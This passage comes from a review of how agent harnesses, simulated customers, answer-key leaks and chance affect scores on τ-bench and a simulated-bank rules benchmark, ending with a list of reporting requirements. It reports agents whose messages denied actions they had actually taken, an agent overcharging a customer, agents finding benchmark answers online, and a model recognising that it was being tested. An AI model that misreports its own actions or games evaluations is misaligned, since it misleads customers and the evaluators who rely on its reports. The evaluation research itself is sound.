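The harness, including this error, therefore plausibly accounts for about 18 of the 30 points between the two published scores. The published numbers don't show how much each remaining difference contributed to the other 12. Cao used a later version of the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues say this version fixed several problems in the tasks and grading, but Cuadron and colleagues found that it still had wrong answer keys. The customer model may also have differed. An earlier study by Cao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the customer. It reports the same airline scores for the same three models, so it probably uses the same runs. HAL's descriptions of the benchmark and the agent don't name a customer model.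 The earlier study also calls the benchmark τ-bench, so the version Cao used is slightly uncertain.

Scores also vary by chance. Cao's figures on how often repeated runs disagree imply that a single run of the 50 tasks usually scores within about 9 points of the agent's long-run average, and an average of four runs within about 4. If GPT-5 was equally consistent in both setups, chance could produce a gap of up to about 10 points. The 12-point remainder is only slightly larger, so the newer version and the customer model may have had little effect. Settling this would require new runs of GPT-5 with both harnesses on both versions, using the same customer model throughout.

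### Five harnesses at a simulated bank

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran a controlled comparison of four open-weight models, which a bank can download and run itself. Each model handled the same 156 cases on banking rules in five harnesses.

The bank's 40-section manual paraphrases EU rules on consumer credit, payments, investor protection, data protection and money laundering. One rule lets customers withdraw from a loan agreement within 14 days. The cases include agreements signed 5, 13, 14, 15 and 30 days earlier. The customer gives only the date, so the agent has to count the days. Another rule forbids the agent from tipping off a customer about a money-laundering report.

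The harnesses used the same rules and tools but supplied information and checked actions differently:

- In the *pipeline*, ordinary code ran every relevant lookup in advance. The model then returned a list of actions and a message in a single reply.
- In the *tool loop*, the model called one tool at a time, with the whole manual in its prompt.
- The *search* harness removed the manual from the tool loop's prompt, so the agent had to search for the relevant sections.
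- The *memory* harness added 80 harmless entries of customer history to the tool loop.
- The *reviewer* harness had the same model, in a separate role, approve or block every write call and message in the tool loop.

A run was correct if the agent took every required action and did not do or say anything forbidden. Code graded all 3,120 runs by checking the executed calls and the messages. The table shows the percentage of correct runs.

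| Harness | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 91.7 | 88.5 | 93.6 | 88.5 |
| Tool loop | 89.7 | 84.6 | 92.3 | 88.5 |
| Search | 82.1 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 87.8 |
| Memory | 88.5 | 85.9 | 91.7 | 87.8 |
| Reviewer | 93.6 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 89.7 |
| Spread (best minus worst) | 11.5 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

Qwen moved the most, from first place with the reviewer to last with search. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash hardly moved. The harnesses' average scores across the four models differed by only 4.8 points, so most of Qwen's change isn't visible in the averages.

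The spread is the gap between the best and worst of five results, so random variation in those results exaggerates the apparent effect of the harness. A test of all five results together still found a clear harness effect for Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The evidence that the effect differs between models is weaker (p = 0.07), so it is too early to label some models as sensitive to the harness and others as robust.

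The reviewer reduced the share of runs with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests, but it used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. Correct runs rose from 69% to 88% for unauthorised payments but stayed at 67% for loan withdrawals. Huyut suggests that the reviewer miscounts the days in the same way as the agent. If so, a few lines of date arithmetic in ordinary code would help more than another model call.

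The harness also affected how well the agent's messages matched its actions. In several pipeline runs, the model listed the loan withdrawal as an action, then corrected its date calculation halfway through the message and told the customer that the deadline had passed. The bank's system processed the withdrawal anyway, but anyone reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. Two LLM judges agreed that the agent had denied its own action in 26% of all runs with a violation, and in 41% of those from the pipeline. The rate may be lower in practice, because the customer's scripted second message asked for an exception as if the agent had already refused.

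All four models were mid-sized and ran without extended reasoning. Stronger models may make fewer date errors and depend less on the harness.

### Crediting the model or the whole system

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between leading models. If $B(M,H)$ is the score of model $M$ in harness $H$, they compare two variances:

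$$\mathrm{HV}(M) = \mathrm{Var}_H[B(M,H)], \qquad \mathrm{MV}(H) = \mathrm{Var}_M[B(M,H)]$$

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks. Scores varied more between harnesses than between models. The variance in a single model's score across harnesses averaged 18.5 squared percentage points, 7.8 times the average variance between models in a single harness (2.4).

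That ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses are compared. The three models chosen had nearly equal coding scores, while the harnesses ranged from one with no retries or checks to one that could detect mistakes and return to an earlier state. Similar models and very different harnesses will always give a high ratio. The same calculation on Huyut's table gives an average HV of about 6.5 and an average MV of about 5.7, for a ratio of 1.1, so the harness and the model mattered about equally on the banking rules. Chance variation adds to both figures and pulls the ratio towards 1, so this ratio isn't precise either.

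Disclosure is justified even without a high ratio, because the harness can reverse a ranking, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini. Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of comparison. Testers can run every model in the same published harness, or they can vary the harness deliberately, using at least two models in at least two harnesses and holding everything else constant. With a single published harness, readers know which setup the ranking applies to, but the test still isn't neutral. Most models scored lower with HAL's Generalist than with the tool-calling agent, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher with it when they ran without high reasoning.

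Developers ship a whole system, not a bare model, so a test of their best setup measures what customers will actually get. Zhang and colleagues accept this argument for deployment, but point out that readers use these scores to compare models. Both uses are legitimate. The finished agent's score is the right one for an operator buying that agent, but it is much less useful to an operator who plans to put the model into its own harness, and may even lead that operator to choose the wrong model.

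The objection also applies only to what the developer ships, which includes an extra passage in the policy if operators can use it too. It doesn't apply to an optimised simulated user, because developers don't supply the customers, and a more cooperative customer raises the score without improving the product.

### When a domain is nearly solved

The best scores on older tasks are now too high to separate models. The telecom domain has 114 tasks, so GLM-5.2's 98% in the runs by Yano and colleagues means about two failures per run, while a model at 99% would fail about one. Even a perfect run would be compatible with a true success rate of about 97%.

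Such a score is still useful for detecting faults. If an agent that normally fails two telecom tasks fails eleven after a change to its prompt, something has probably broken. The score also shows that the model can guide a simulated customer through a long repair in at least one harness. It doesn't show that the agent followed every rule along the way, or that it would cope with a harder domain such as banking, where the top score in the Artificial Analysis ranking is only 51.3%.

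HAL tracks saturation by counting the tasks that at least one agent has solved. This measure is lenient because it includes lucky passes and the refusal tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. A domain can therefore look saturated while every agent still fails many of its tasks.

### Public tasks and answer keys

τ-bench's tasks and answer keys are public, so they can end up in a model's training data or in the prompt during the test. The second happened on HAL with the "few-shot" agent from the official τ-bench repository. This agent shows the model a file of worked examples before it starts. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 testing models with it when an automated analysis of the traces showed that the file contained examples from the test set. They excluded all of the agent's results from their analysis, and HAL removed the agent from its public ranking in December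 2025.

With the leaked examples available, Claude Opus 4.1 still charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Neither the scores nor the model's behaviour was good enough to reveal the leak, so a mediocre score doesn't prove that a test was free of leaked examples.

Agents with web access can also find a benchmark's answers online. On AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent came across the correct answer in a published dataset or paper. In at least two of them, the agent continued without using it. They report no such case on τ-bench, but their Generalist agent had a search engine while serving airline customers. Removing tools that the job doesn't require would prevent agents from finding answers this way.

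Leaks into training data are harder to prove. Sierra's March 2026 revision makes one easy check possible because it reversed some answer keys. In one task, the correct answer changed from giving Noah Muller a $50 certificate to giving him nothing. In another, the old answer was to change the flights on a Detroit–LaGuardia booking to fly to JFK instead, and the new answer is to cancel the booking and make another. A model that had memorised the old keys would tend to repeat the old answers. One old answer isn't proof, since a model could also give Muller the certificate by reading the policy leniently, but repeating the old answers across all the reversed keys would be suspicious.

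Private tasks avoid most of this, at a price. Outsiders found many of τ-bench's wrong keys precisely because they could read them.

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In one AssistantBench run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an online dataset containing the question it had been given, and noted that the dataset appeared to be a benchmark for AI systems. Neither HAL's analysis of the τ-bench traces nor Huyut's banking study measured how often agents suspect they are being tested, or whether they follow the policy more carefully when they do.

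### What a report has to state

For a reader to compare a score with another one, the report needs to state:

- the exact model version, the provider, the reasoning setting and the date of the runs
- the harness, including the full prompt, the tools, any memory or reviewer, the retry rules and the step limit
- how the agent gets the policy and documents, and the search method if it has to look for them
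- the model that plays the customer, with its prompt and any changes to it
- the version of the tasks and answer keys, down to the exact revision, and any tasks left out
- the grading method, and how many runs ended without a grade
- the number of runs per task, the measure (such as pass^1 or pass^4) and the margin of error
- whether the agent had web access or worked examples, and how the testers checked for leaked answers
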